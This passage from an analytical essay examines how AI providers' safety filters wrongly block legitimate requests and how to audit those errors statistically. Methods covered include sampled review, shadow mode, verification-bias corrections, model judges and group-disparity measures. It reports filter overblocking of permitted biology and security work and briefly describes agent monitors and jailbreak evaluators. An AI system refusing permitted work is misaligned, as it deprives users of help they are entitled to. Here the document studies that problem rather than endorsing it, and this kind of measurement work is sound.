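Fallback also gives the provider a reason to block more, because it makes each wrongful block less harmful. If the weaker model preserves 90% of an answer's value, C_block falls to a tenth, and the threshold in the earlier example drops from about 0.01% to about 0.001%. The provider should then divert answers that are 99.995% likely to be harmless, which the earlier threshold would have let through. Users might therefore lose more in total, even though they lose less from each block.

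A provider also has to count only the additional harm that the stronger model could do, because the fallback model answers the same question. For a question about lab results, both models are safe and probably good enough, so diverting it makes little difference. The hard cases are advanced questions, where the stronger model is much more useful to both scientists and attackers.

### Narrower rules

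A provider can remove a wrongful block entirely if it can describe the harmless work well enough to allow it. The September decision to permit vulnerability searches in source code removed such a block for a whole category of defensive work.

Anthropic's tests support the decision to let Fable 5.1 search for vulnerabilities. In an evaluation based on widely used open-source programs, Mythos 5.1 found a vulnerability in 78.7% of trials, while Opus 5, which already allowed such searches, found one in 79.4%. Allowing them in Fable 5.1 therefore gave attackers little that they couldn't get from Opus 5. The models differed more in exploiting the vulnerabilities, where Mythos 5.1 achieved the top score on 17 targets and Opus 5 on 4. It makes sense for a filter to be strictest where the stronger model adds the most, and a rule that allows finding vulnerabilities but restricts exploiting them fits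 that pattern fairly closely.

Defenders sometimes need to do work that isn't permitted. techtipsy describes an engineer's need to know whether a publicly available attack could work against their own services, so that they can fix the most urgent problems first. Finding out requires adapting the attack and trying it, which looks the same as preparing a real one. Fable 5.1 still handed exploit generation, penetration testing and searches of compiled binaries to an Opus model.

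Biology has a similar line between education and professional research. The August rewrite helped patients, students and clinicians, but Anthropic still advised against using Fable 5 or 5.1 for professional biology research and drug development, so the people with the most to gain from a model that can design proteins could not rely on it for that work. More examples or clearer rules won't solve this while vaccine laboratories and weapons programmes can use the same protocol.

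### Checking who is asking

In scientific, medical and security work, information about the user can help a filter distinguish legitimate requests from harmful ones when the text alone can't. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 unverified people who ask for help with a penetration test intends a real attack, but only 1 in 100,000 verified testers does. If the filter's threshold for blocking is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a real attack, it should block the first group and help the second, even if their requests are identical.

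Anthropic runs two programmes on this principle. The Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to Mythos with safeguards adapted to biological research, while the other safeguards stay in place. The Cyber Verification Program initially offered certain Opus and Sonnet models with reduced restrictions. In September, Anthropic planned to add Mythos to it soon. Mythos 5.1 was then available only to a set of US organisations, and the life sciences programme had just enrolled its first participants in partnership with the US government. By November, Anthropic said it had recently expanded both programmes and invited organisations to apply for Mythos 5.2 through them.

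Access by application is probably the best available answer for professional dual-use work, but it puts some of the burden of filtering on the applicant. techtipsy objects to sending an identity document, waiting several business days and giving up any exemption from data retention, with no guarantee of approval. Large companies can assign someone to handle the paperwork. A freelance developer with an urgent bug probably can't wait, and students or independent researchers may have no employer to vouch for them. Someone who handles a client's confidential code may not be free to accept the retention terms.

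Verification can also fail. An impostor who gets through, or a thief who steals a verified account, gains access to the material the filters are meant to protect. This gives the provider a reason to be strict, but strict checks will turn away some genuine researchers. A wrongful rejection is a false positive about a person, and it can last for months and affect every request that person would have made. To measure the burden of verified access on legitimate researchers, a provider would have to record how long applicants wait, how many legitimate ones it rejects and how many give up before they finish the form.

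## Estimating how much legitimate content is removed

A provider can estimate how much legitimate content its output filter removes by having people read a few hundred of the drafts it blocked. This works because every wrongly blocked draft is among them or among the other blocked drafts. It is much harder to estimate how many prohibited answers got through, or how many questions people stopped asking.

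### A worked audit

Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, and its written policy prohibits 100 of the answers. If its output filter has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.05%, then each day it correctly blocks 95 answers and wrongly blocks about 5,000 of the other 9,999,900. Its precision is just under 2%.

The provider doesn't know these rates, but it can count the 5,095 blocks in its logs. To estimate how many were wrongful, it stores every blocked draft, randomly selects 400, and has reviewers compare each one with the written policy. Suppose they judge that 392 were allowed and 8 prohibited. The estimate is then 98% of 5,095, or about 4,990 wrongful blocks. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 4,900 to 5,040. Intervals calculated this way contain the true number in about 95 of 100 such audits.

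The false positive rate is 4,990 divided by the number of allowed answers. The provider doesn't know that number exactly, but it can use the total of 10 million exchanges instead, because prohibited answers are far too rare to affect the result. This gives 0.05%.

Labelling a random sample of traffic instead would take far more work. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) sets a target of estimates within 20% of the true value, with 95% probability. Meeting it with a random sample takes about 1.96² × (1 − p) / (0.2² × p) labels, where p is the share of exchanges that were wrongly blocked. If p is 0.05%, reviewers need to read about 190,000 exchanges, fewer than 100 of which will be wrongful blocks. At two minutes each, that takes more than 6,000 hours. Labelling the 400 blocked drafts takes about 13 hours and gives a margin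 of error below 2%.

The confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error within that day's blocks. One person with an automated script could cause hundreds of a day's blocks, so the provider should spread its sample over several weeks. Reviewers should also note whether any of the 8 prohibited drafts would have gone to someone doing legitimate dual-use work, since those blocks are collateral suppression too.

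### Precision when violations are rare

Precision depends heavily on how many people ask for prohibited content. In the table, the filter and the total traffic stay the same, and only the number of prohibited answers changes.

| Prohibited answers per day | Correct blocks | Wrongful blocks | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 5,000 | 16% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 4,995 | 66% |
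| 100,000 | 95,000 | 4,950 | 95% |

Legitimate users lose about 5,000 permitted answers a day in every row. If attackers flooded the service with prohibited requests, the filter's precision would rise from 2% to 95%, but users would lose just as many permitted answers. A provider that publishes its filter's precision should therefore also publish the number of wrongful blocks.

Overall accuracy is even less informative. The filter in the first row is 99.95% accurate, but a filter that blocked nothing would be 99.999% accurate. Wei and colleagues show the same problem with a filter run on 1.7 million comments from Civil Comments. It blocked any comment containing one of ten keywords and was nearly 95% accurate, but it caught only 33% of the toxic comments, and 42% of its blocks were wrong.

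When a filter's precision is very low, the number of blocks closely tracks the number of wrongful blocks, which makes an auditor's work easier. Suppose blocks on the invented service fell by 55%, the drop that Anthropic reported for Fable 5.2. About 2,290 blocks would remain, of which between 2,200 (if the filter still caught all 95 prohibited answers) and 2,290 (if it caught none) would be wrongful. Wrongful blocks would have fallen by 54% to 56%, whatever happened to recall. A provider that has confirmed its precision is this low can follow wrongful blocks from day to day with its ordinary logs, and occasionally label a new sample to check that precision hasn't changed.

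### What blocked drafts leave out

Reviewers can't estimate recall from the blocked drafts alone, because the prohibited answers that the filter missed are among the answers it let through. On the invented service, 5 of the almost 10 million answers that got through are prohibited. Reviewers who read 190,000 of those answers, chosen at random, would have about a 9% chance of finding any of the 5.

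Answers that the filter cut off are hard to judge. An answer cut off after a harmless paragraph about a pathogen might have continued with instructions for growing it or with a history of the vaccine. Reviewers who judge only the fragment will probably count some correct blocks as wrongful.

When a filter blocks a request at the input, the model writes no draft for reviewers to judge. Suppose an input filter caused 1,500 of the 5,095 blocks, and reviewers find that 98% of the other 3,595 were wrongful. That makes about 3,520 wrongful blocks. Any number of the 1,500 input blocks could also be wrongful, so the total is between about 3,520 and 5,020.

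The audit also misses people who have given up on the model. Suppose toxicologists ask 1,000 questions a day and the filter wrongly blocks 200 of the answers. If half of the toxicologists leave, wrongful blocks fall to 100 a day, so the provider's figures improve even though 500 questions a day now go unasked.

### Shadow mode and replay

In shadow mode, the model finishes each answer and the filter only records what it would have done, so reviewers can judge complete answers. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) gives an example from a monitor for an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself. One of the monitor's rules flagged repeated boilerplate as a sign of fabricated content. On the first day in production, it wrongly flagged a star-rating field that about ten sources legitimately shared. If the monitor had been enforcing its decisions, this false positive would have occurred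 every day. The developers fixed the rule the same day. Their offline tests had shown no false positives, but they covered only four cases and were unlikely to reveal such a problem.

The monitor then ran for 26 days without firing. That is encouraging, but a monitor that raised a false alarm every nine days on average would still have about a 5% chance of going 26 days without one. A monitor that never fires also provides no evidence about its recall.

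Shadow mode gives only a flag rate, such as the 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues reported for their final weapons filter. They could have estimated a false positive rate from this by labelling a sample of the flagged exchanges.

Providers can't safely run a filter in shadow mode if it is the only protection against weapons instructions, but they can test a new filter this way while the old one keeps blocking. Users won't react to blocks that don't happen, so the test can't show how many would rephrase their questions or leave.

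A provider can also rerun stored requests that were blocked, with the input filter off, and have reviewers judge the drafts, as long as no user sees them. It can run a new filter on old conversations to predict how often the filter will fire, but the prediction depends on which conversations it uses. Cunningham and colleagues set two of their systems to the same refusal rate on WildChat, but one refused almost twice as much production traffic as the other. A provider's own recent traffic would probably give a better prediction, if the provider has been allowed to keep it.

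### Letting some blocked content through

The payment company Stripe had a harder version of this problem, because it couldn't tell whether a blocked payment was fraudulent by inspecting it. It learned of fraud when cardholders disputed charges, and they had no charge to dispute if the payment was blocked. Manapat's *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* describes the solution of letting a random share of the suspicious payments through.

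In Manapat's example, a fraud filter flags 100,000 of a million payments, and the company lets 5% of these, or 5,000, go ahead. Of those, 4,000 prove fraudulent, so precision is 80% and the flagged payments include an estimated 80,000 cases of fraud. Another 10,000 cases appear among the unflagged payments, so recall is 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89%.

A better version lets through many payments with scores just above the threshold, where the filter is least certain, and almost none with the highest scores. Each payment let through is then weighted by one divided by its chance of getting through, so a payment with a 20% chance counts as five. Manapat suggests setting a budget for the fraud this allows, such as $10,000 a month. A small budget makes the estimate less precise because it requires letting payments through with lower chances. A payment with a 1 in 1,000 chance counts as a thousand,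 so a single one can change the estimate substantially.

On the invented chatbot service, letting 5% of blocked drafts through would release about 255 a day, including about 5 prohibited ones. The filter already misses 5 a day, so this would roughly double the prohibited answers that reach users. That may be acceptable for rude language but clearly isn't for weapons instructions.

Chatbot providers also have less need for this method, because they can read a blocked draft. It would mainly help them study users. The method randomly selects which blocked users receive the answer, so a provider could compare how often those users and the ones who stayed blocked return over the next month. If the users who stayed blocked ask fewer questions, the difference is a fair estimate of how many questions the blocks discouraged.

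Manapat also reports that a year after Stripe began blocking payments, a new model built in the same way performed much worse. The company had no outcomes for the payments it had blocked, so the new model couldn't learn from them. The same could happen to an output filter if its developers train it only on answers that an earlier filter let through.

### Sampling by the filter's score

Reviewers can find rare violations faster if they look mostly at items that a classifier scores as likely violations. In stratified sampling, the provider sorts items into groups by score, labels a random sample from each group, and weights each result by the size of its group. Wei and colleagues recommend first labelling a few items from every group, then labelling more from the groups with the most uncertain results. In their test, the best version of this method needed about half as many labels as random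 sampling to estimate how much toxicity a keyword filter had missed. A poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because humans still assign the labels.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that Pinterest has used every day for more than a year to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. Pinterest samples each post with a probability proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score, then corrects for these unequal probabilities in the estimate. Rule-breaking posts were 6 to 11 times as common in these samples as in samples based on views alone.

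Sampling high-scoring posts too heavily can make the estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, sampling by the fourth power of the risk score made the confidence interval 2.9 times as wide as sampling by the score itself, because the few low-scoring posts that entered the sample had very large weights.

This won't solve the recall problem on the invented service. Even with an 11-fold improvement, reviewers would find only one missed answer in every 180,000 they read. Sampling by score is more useful for deciding whether to move the threshold. Suppose 2,000 of the 5,095 blocked drafts score just above the current threshold. If reviewers label 200 of these and find nothing prohibited, the 2,000 could still contain almost 30 prohibited drafts, nearly a third of all the drafts the filter correctly blocks. The provider should probably read all 2,000 before raising the threshold.

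### Verification bias

An audit can produce badly wrong error rates if reviewers check a far larger share of blocked answers than of other answers and then pool the results. Suppose the provider labels its 400 blocked drafts and 400 answers that the filter let through, and all of the latter are allowed. In the pooled sample, the filter blocked 392 of 792 allowed answers and all 8 prohibited ones. This suggests a false positive rate of 49% and a recall of 100%, when the true figures are 0.05% and 95%.

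Medical researchers call this verification bias, because doctors verify a test result with a more reliable procedure mainly when it is positive. Begg and Greenes published a simple correction in 1983. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with an invented study in which 500 patients have a scan for cancer and some then have a biopsy.

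| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the biopsied patients, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a recall of 91%. But doctors biopsied only a tenth of the patients with normal scans, so the 5 cancers they found in that group represent about 50. Scaling up the counts for both abnormal and normal scans gives a recall of 67 out of 117, or 57%, and lowers the false positive rate from 42% to 9%.

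Precision is 67% with or without the correction. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) explains that this holds as long as the decision to verify depends only on the test result. A random sample of blocked drafts meets this condition, but a sample of appeals doesn't. Suppose a filter makes 1,000 blocks, of which 150 are wrongful. If 40% of the wrongly blocked users appeal and only 10% of the others do, reviewers will see 60 wrongful blocks among 145 appeals. They would conclude that 41% of blocks are wrongful, when the true figure is 15%.

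The correction depends on reviewers finding enough missed cases to scale up. In the cancer example, finding one missed cancer instead of two would raise the corrected recall from 77% to 87%, and finding none would raise it to 100%. Cronin and Vickers also describe a real study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected recall of 100% based on no missed cases, where finding just one would have reduced it to 70%.

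The provider's 400 unblocked answers are even less adequate. With no prohibited answers among them, the corrected recall is 100%, but a single one would represent about 25,000 missed answers a day and lower the estimate to 0.4%.

### Mistakes by human reviewers

Real reviewers will sometimes be wrong, unlike the reviewers in the example so far. One likely cause is knowing that the filter blocked a draft, which may make a borderline answer look worse. Suppose this leads them to call 5% of the harmless drafts prohibited, so that they count about 372 harmless drafts instead of 392. The estimated number of wrongful blocks would fall by only 5%, to about 4,740, but estimated precision would rise from 2% to 7%.

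To keep the filter's decisions from biasing reviewers, the provider can mix blocked drafts with unblocked ones on the same topics and hide the filter's score. It could also measure this bias by telling a random half of the reviewers which drafts the filter blocked and comparing their labels with the other half's.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) used blind review to check an automated evaluator designed to detect successful jailbreaks. The evaluator disagreed with the first human label on 84 responses. New reviewers, who saw only the request and the response, changed the human label in 18 of these cases, so more than a fifth of the evaluator's apparent errors were probably errors by the first human labellers.

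That figure may still overstate the evaluator's accuracy. The reviewers rechecked only the cases where the evaluator and the first labeller disagreed, so every label they changed raised the evaluator's measured accuracy. They could not find cases where both had made the same mistake. A provider that rechecks only the blocks its reviewers called wrongful will make its filter look better for the same reason. It should also recheck a random sample of the other blocks.

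### Correcting a model judge

Language models can label far more text than people can. Dobi and colleagues report that using them at Pinterest cut the cost of measurement to less than a tenth of the cost of human review. But a model's labeling mistakes can seriously distort the estimate, even if its accuracy seems high.

Suppose a model labels all 5,095 blocked drafts and calls 4,610 of them harmless, or 90.5%. A comparison with human labels shows that it recognises 92% of harmless drafts as harmless (its sensitivity) and 90% of prohibited drafts as prohibited (its specificity). The Rogan-Gladen correction, which comes from research on disease screening, uses these rates to work back to the true share:

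true share = (measured share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here, that is (0.905 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.92 + 0.90 − 1), or 98%, which gives about 5,000 wrongful blocks. Without the correction, the count of wrongful blocks is about 390 too low, and the count of correct blocks is 485 instead of 95, which makes the filter look five times as precise as it is.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction for model judges. They show that it still works if the human-labelled items contain a different mix of harmless and prohibited text, provided the judge's two error rates stay the same.

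Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that a judge's error rates can vary a great deal. The formula's denominator measures how well the judge tells the two kinds of item apart, from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect judgment. When Mistral Large marked biology answers as right or wrong, the denominator was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. Dividing by 0.09 multiplies any error in the numerator by about 11. Fiedler also found a case in which using one set of error rates for two models made the better model look worse.

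The judge's error rates could differ between an old filter and a new one. If the new filter has stopped making obvious mistakes, the harmless drafts it still blocks will be harder for the judge to recognise. A provider comparing the two filters should therefore measure the judge's error rates separately on the drafts each one blocks.

Model judges are even less reliable on traffic that the filter let through. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule and a judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless items, about half of its flags will be wrong. On the invented service, such a judge would flag about 10,000 harmless answers a day, when there are only 5 prohibited ones to find. It could still narrow the search, but people would have to check the answers it flagged.

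### Combining model and human labels

Prediction-powered inference is another way to correct a model judge's estimate. It takes the judge's average over all items and subtracts the judge's average error on a random subset that humans have also labelled.

Suppose a harassment filter blocks 50,000 messages a day, and a judge calls 54% of them harmless. People label 400 of those messages and call 60% harmless, while the judge calls 55% of the same 400 harmless. The judge's estimate is 5 percentage points too low on the subset, so the corrected estimate for all blocked messages is 59%. If the judge and the people disagree on 10% of the subset, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points. With the human labels alone, the margin would be about 5 points, and people would have to label about 960 messages to reduce it to 3.

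The method doesn't always help. On the first invented service, 98% of the blocks are wrongful, so 400 human labels already give a margin of about 1.3 points. According to the variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), adding the judge from the previous example would roughly double that margin, because the judge makes more mistakes than there are prohibited drafts. The provider would do better to use the human labels alone.

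A refinement called PPI++ makes this choice automatically by giving the judge less weight when it adds little information. With enough labels, it should do no worse than human labels alone. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites earlier work in which prediction-powered inference sometimes did worse with very few human labels, and sets a minimum of 15 labels. The human-labelled items must also be a random sample of the same blocks. Lee and colleagues show that the method can be biased if the two sets differ, which is one reason they prefer the Rogan-Gladen correction.

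### When nobody may read the text

All of these methods need someone to read at least some of the blocked text. Some companies pay for AI services whose providers promise not to store customer data or let staff see it. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) studies what such a provider, for example Microsoft, where the three work, could still learn about a filter.

CorrectGuard is a separate evaluator that predicts whether a filter's decision was right. It is trained on public texts with known labels, then used to assess decisions on private text that no person sees. Faulkner and colleagues tested it with three open-weight filters and 13 public datasets. In each test, they left one dataset out of the evaluator's training data and used it as a stand-in for private traffic.

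An evaluator that assumed the three filters were always right would have been correct 58%, 68% and 69% of the time. The best version of the evaluator for each filter, which used the language model GPT-5.4 and ten labelled examples, was correct 84%, 79% and 83% of the time. So the evaluator can detect many of the filters' mistakes in kinds of text it hasn't learned from.

These results are less promising for wrongful blocks. The three filters wrongly flagged only 6% to 10% of harmless texts on average but missed 46% to 59% of harmful ones, so CorrectGuard may mostly have learned to recognise misses. OpenOrca, the only dataset made up entirely of harmless requests, resembles ordinary traffic more than a collection of attacks does, and even methods that helped on 11 of the 13 datasets brought no improvement on it.

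CorrectGuard also can't reliably estimate how many mistakes a filter makes in total. Among the versions that gave probabilities, the typical gap between confidence and actual accuracy was at least 20 percentage points. If such an evaluator estimated that 78% of the 5,095 blocks were wrongful when 98% were, the provider would report about 4,000 wrongful blocks instead of 5,000, and a precision of 22% instead of 2%. An error of that size across all traffic would make it impossible to detect a false positive rate of 0.05%.

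The evaluator is better at ranking decisions by how likely they are to be correct. In one pairing, the filter was right about 37 percentage points more often in the top fifth of the evaluator's ranking than in the bottom fifth. Faulkner and colleagues therefore recommend the evaluator for choosing which decisions to send to a stronger automated check, but not for measuring a filter's overall accuracy.

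Stricter privacy rules prevent even a model from reading the text. For this case, the researchers reduced each text to a fingerprint, a string of 3,072 ones and zeros with random noise added. An evaluator that used only the fingerprints and the filters' decisions was hardly more accurate than one that assumed the filters were always right. Its accuracy was 0.9 points higher for one filter, 3.1 points higher for another and 0.5 points lower for the third.

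A provider with access to the filter's internal state can also use the method in *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), which learns from labelled examples how that state differs when the filter is wrong, then monitors for changes without new labels. In a test with Llama Guard 3, it detected all ten simulated attack campaigns, but attacks made up a median of 11.5% of traffic by the time it did. A doubling of wrongful blocks from 0.05% to 0.1% of traffic would be a far smaller change to detect.

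The provider could also ask blocked users for permission to read their drafts. Suppose a tenth agree, and reviewers find 500 of their 510 drafts harmless. The provider then knows only that between 500 and 5,085 of the day's blocks were wrongful, unless it assumes that the other users' drafts were similar. That assumption is risky because a company with confidential drug research is much less likely to agree than a student with a question about lab results.

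## Comparing topics and communities

The invented service from the last section handles 10 million exchanges a day and wrongly blocks about 5,000 allowed answers, a false positive rate of 0.05%. Suppose reviewers also record the topic of each blocked draft and find that 60% of the wrongful blocks are about biology, which makes up 2% of traffic.

| | Allowed answers | Wrongful blocks | False positive rate |
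|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 200,000 | 3,000 | 1.5% |
| Everything else | 9,800,000 | 2,000 | 0.02% |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 5,000 | 0.05% |

The filter is more than 70 times as likely to block an allowed answer about biology as one about anything else, and the overall rate does not show this difference.

The breakdown takes little extra work. The 392 wrongful blocks in the audit sample are enough to estimate biology's share of the errors to within about 5 percentage points. A language model can estimate biology's share of traffic by sorting a random sample of 10,000 exchanges by topic. Together, the two estimates put biology's false positive rate between roughly 1.3% and 1.7%.

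### A ceiling on the suppression ratio

Biology's suppression ratio, its false positive rate divided by the overall rate, is 30. The overall rate includes each group's own content, which limits the ratio. If a group accounts for a share s of allowed content, the overall rate is at least s times the group's rate, so the ratio can't exceed 1/s. A group with half the allowed content can't have a ratio above 2, even if all the wrongly blocked content comes from that group.

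Large groups therefore look better than small ones with the same problem. In the table, each group's false positive rate is ten times everyone else's.

| Group's share of allowed content | Highest possible ratio | Suppression ratio | Ratio to everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 10% | 10 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.8 | 10 |
| 80% | 1.25 | 1.2 | 10 |

Comparing the group with everyone else avoids the problem. The formula R(1 − s)/(1 − sR) converts a published suppression ratio R to this comparison if the group's share, s, is known. For biology, where R is 30 and s is 0.02, this gives 30 × 0.98/0.4, or 73.5.

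### Ratios, differences and the burden on each user

Researchers disagree about whether to use ratios or differences. Proebsting and colleagues chose a ratio partly because it highlights disparities even when the rates are small. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) similarly argues that differences give too little weight to disparities in rare events. Žliobaitė (2015), in *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning*, recommends differences because ratios grow very fast when rates are low and can easily mislead.

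The difference and the ratio between two rates can each mislead. If the rate of wrongful blocks is 1.5% for biology and 0.02% for everyone else, the difference of 1.48 percentage points sounds minor, although it represents nearly all of biology's wrongful blocks. If an update then cuts the rates to 0.3% and 0.002%, the ratio doubles to about 150, although biologists lose only a fifth as many answers as before.

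A ratio also depends on which outcome one counts. *No-Free-Fairness* cites the "four-fifths rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which requires the ratio of selection rates to be at least 0.8. On the invented service, 98.5% of allowed biology answers get through, compared with 99.98% of other allowed answers. The ratio is 0.985, so the filter easily meets the rule. But if one counts blocks instead, the rates are 1.5% and 0.02%, so the filter blocks allowed biology answers about 75 times as often as the others.

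*Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis* (2026) compares five face-recognition classifiers and finds that their fairness ranking can depend on whether error rates are compared as ratios or as differences. It is safest to publish both groups' rates with their confidence intervals, as *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) recommends, and let readers calculate whichever comparison they want.

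None of these measures shows how many answers each user loses. Suppose half of the 200,000 biology exchanges come from 2,000 researchers who each have 50 a day, and half from 50,000 casual users who each have two. At a wrongful block rate of 1.5%, a researcher loses an answer on most days, while a casual user loses about one a month. The rate per exchange is the same for both, but the researcher loses 25 times as many answers. A provider should also report wrongful blocks per user, preferably with the share of users who have several in a week.

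### Groups when the provider doesn't know its users

Chatbot providers usually don't know a user's profession, ethnicity or religion, so they have to define groups by something they can observe. The easiest is the product each person used. A provider knows which exchanges came from its coding tool, but that group mixes security researchers with people building recipe websites.

Topic is more useful because filters target topics, and a language model can assign one to each exchange. Language is also easy to detect, but people use different languages for different things. For example, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) found in *Clio* that Japanese and Chinese conversations with Claude were more likely to discuss elder care. A filter that treated every language alike could still block a larger share of conversations in one language if its speakers asked more medical questions, so the provider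 should compare languages within each topic.

Dialect and profession are harder to identify. Someone who asks for help with a patient's discharge letter may be a doctor, a medical student or the patient, so the request is better evidence of the type of work ("clinical documentation") than of the person's profession.

Mistakes in sorting exchanges usually make gaps look smaller. Suppose a topic classifier finds 90% of the biology exchanges but also labels 2% of the others as biology. Because other topics are much more common, more than half of the exchanges it labels as biology are about something else. If the classifier's mistakes are independent of the filter's, biology's measured false positive rate drops from 1.5% to about 0.7%. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) derives expressions for this kind of error, including its effect on false positive rates, which an analyst can use to estimate a plausible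 range.

The gap can also look too large if the provider uses the filter's own category as the topic of a blocked draft. If a biology filter wrongly fires on a cooking question, the error would then count towards biology, but the exchange would not count in biology's traffic. The provider should use the same topic classifier for blocked and unblocked exchanges.

### Text about a community and text by its members

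An audit can measure how often a filter blocks text by members of a community or text about that community. A gay man's request for tax advice is only the first kind, and a straight teacher's lesson on the history of gay rights is only the second. Most audits measure only text about communities, because anyone can read a text and see whom it mentions.

The difference in wrongful blocking between topics can be much larger than the difference between communities. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 2% of allowed answers about LGBT subjects and 0.05% of all others. If 3% of LGBT users' exchanges concern those subjects, compared with 0.5% of other people's, LGBT users lose 0.11% of their allowed answers and others lose 0.06%. The rate of wrongful blocking is 40 times as high for LGBT subjects as for other subjects, but less than twice as high for LGBT users as for other users.

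Neither figure can replace the other. The first is more relevant to a teacher or novelist who regularly writes about the subject. The second would also include errors unrelated to the subject, such as those caused by dialect. To measure the second, a provider could ask a random sample of users to volunteer information about themselves, although those who agree may not be typical. Error rates may also miss part of the harm to members. Hartmann and colleagues cite research in which wrongful removal of disability-related content led people to censor themselves and withdraw from platforms.

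### Clustering blocked conversations

A provider can only compare the groups it has thought of. Clio, which Anthropic introduced in December 2024, is a tool for finding groups in the conversations themselves. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Another program converts the summaries into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the standard k-means algorithm clusters similar summaries. The language model then names and describes each cluster and arranges them into broader categories.

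Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to check Anthropic's safety classifiers on a random sample of conversations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave each conversation a concern score from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers flagged. The two measures were generally consistent, with a correlation of 0.71. A high share of flagged conversations in a cluster with a low average concern score suggested wrongful flags.

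Probably no one would have anticipated several such clusters. The classifiers often flagged requests for help with CVs and job applications, perhaps because these contain a lot of personal information, as do attempts to track people. They also flagged harmless questions about programming for security or networking, about choosing profile pictures, and about the combat statistics of creatures in the game Dungeons & Dragons.

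The study published no false positive rates for these clusters. It also treated the concern scores as correct, so it would have missed any topic that Claude and the classifiers both misjudged. But a run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so this is a cheap way to find topics for human reviewers to check.

Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and opened it to some outsiders. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes studies by Stanford, Oxford and the evaluator METR, each covering roughly 250,000 conversations. The researchers wrote the questions that Claude answered about each conversation, but saw only aggregated results. None of the studies was about wrongful blocks, but outside researchers could study them under the same arrangement.

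Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) also warns, based on the pilot, that cluster descriptions sometimes "assume the worst", partly because the prompts encourage Claude to name harmful behaviour. A cluster of harmless toxicology questions could therefore get an alarming title, and a reviewer who read only the title might conclude that the filter should have blocked them. Clusters also differ between runs on the same data, so one can shrink after an update even if the filter hasn't improved. Anthropic recommends fixed categories for counting and clusters for understanding what each category contains.

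Privacy protections limit what clustering can reveal about small communities. The tool drops clusters with too few users or conversations, and Anthropic plans to raise those minimums substantially. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which studies how cluster summaries could leak private information, gives a cluster of fewer than 50 chats as an example of one that is too small. *Urania* (2025) offers differential privacy, a formal guarantee that limits how much any one person's data can affect the output. This normally requires random noise, which distorts small counts more than large ones. Tamkin and colleagues say that Anthropic doesn't apply the minimum sizes in internal safety work, but restricts the results to a few authorised staff.

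### Small groups and many comparisons

Even without privacy limits, small groups have few wrongful blocks to count. The table shows 95% confidence intervals for three communities that each have an observed false positive rate of 0.05%, assuming reviewers read every blocked draft.

| Allowed answers | Wrongful blocks | 95% interval for the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 100 | 0.041% to 0.061% |
| 20,000 | 10 | 0.024% to 0.092% |
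| 2,000 | 1 | 0.001% to 0.28% |

The smallest community could have more than five times the average rate, or a rate close to zero. Thirty days of data would narrow its interval to between 0.034% and 0.071%. These intervals assume that blocks are independent. If blocks come in runs of eight within a session, the intervals should be almost three times as wide.

Chance also creates gaps when a provider compares many groups. Suppose 100 communities each have 20,000 allowed answers a day and the same true wrongful-block rate of 0.05%. Each would average 10 wrongful blocks a day, but on a typical day the community with the most would have about 19 and the one with the fewest about 3. Comparing only those two would suggest a sixfold disparity even though their true rates are equal.

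In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) show that common summaries of group gaps, including the largest difference and the largest ratio, are too high on average for this reason. They propose measuring the variance between groups and subtracting the part that chance would produce. In simulations with 100 equally well-served groups, the usual confidence interval for the uncorrected variance never included the true value of zero. The interval for their corrected variance included it more than 99% of the time.

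A provider also needs to know which groups have a problem. If it tests 100 equally treated groups at the usual 5% level, it should expect about five false alarms. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) gives a method for limiting the expected share of false alarms among the groups flagged. The paper applies it, with a 10% limit, to data on COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. It tests 58 combinations of race, sex and age, and flags groups whose false positive rates are more than 5 percentage points above average.

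Certifying that groups have no serious problem requires a stricter standard, because a false assurance does more harm than an unnecessary investigation. For certification, Cherian and Candès calculate bounds that are likely to hold for every group at once. The margin also has to suit the filter, since a test for a gap of 5 points would not flag even biology, at 1.5%.

### Borrowing information from similar groups

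Groups shrink quickly when a provider combines characteristics. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dataset of 5,000 diabetes patients that includes 620 women over 80, only six of whom are Hispanic.

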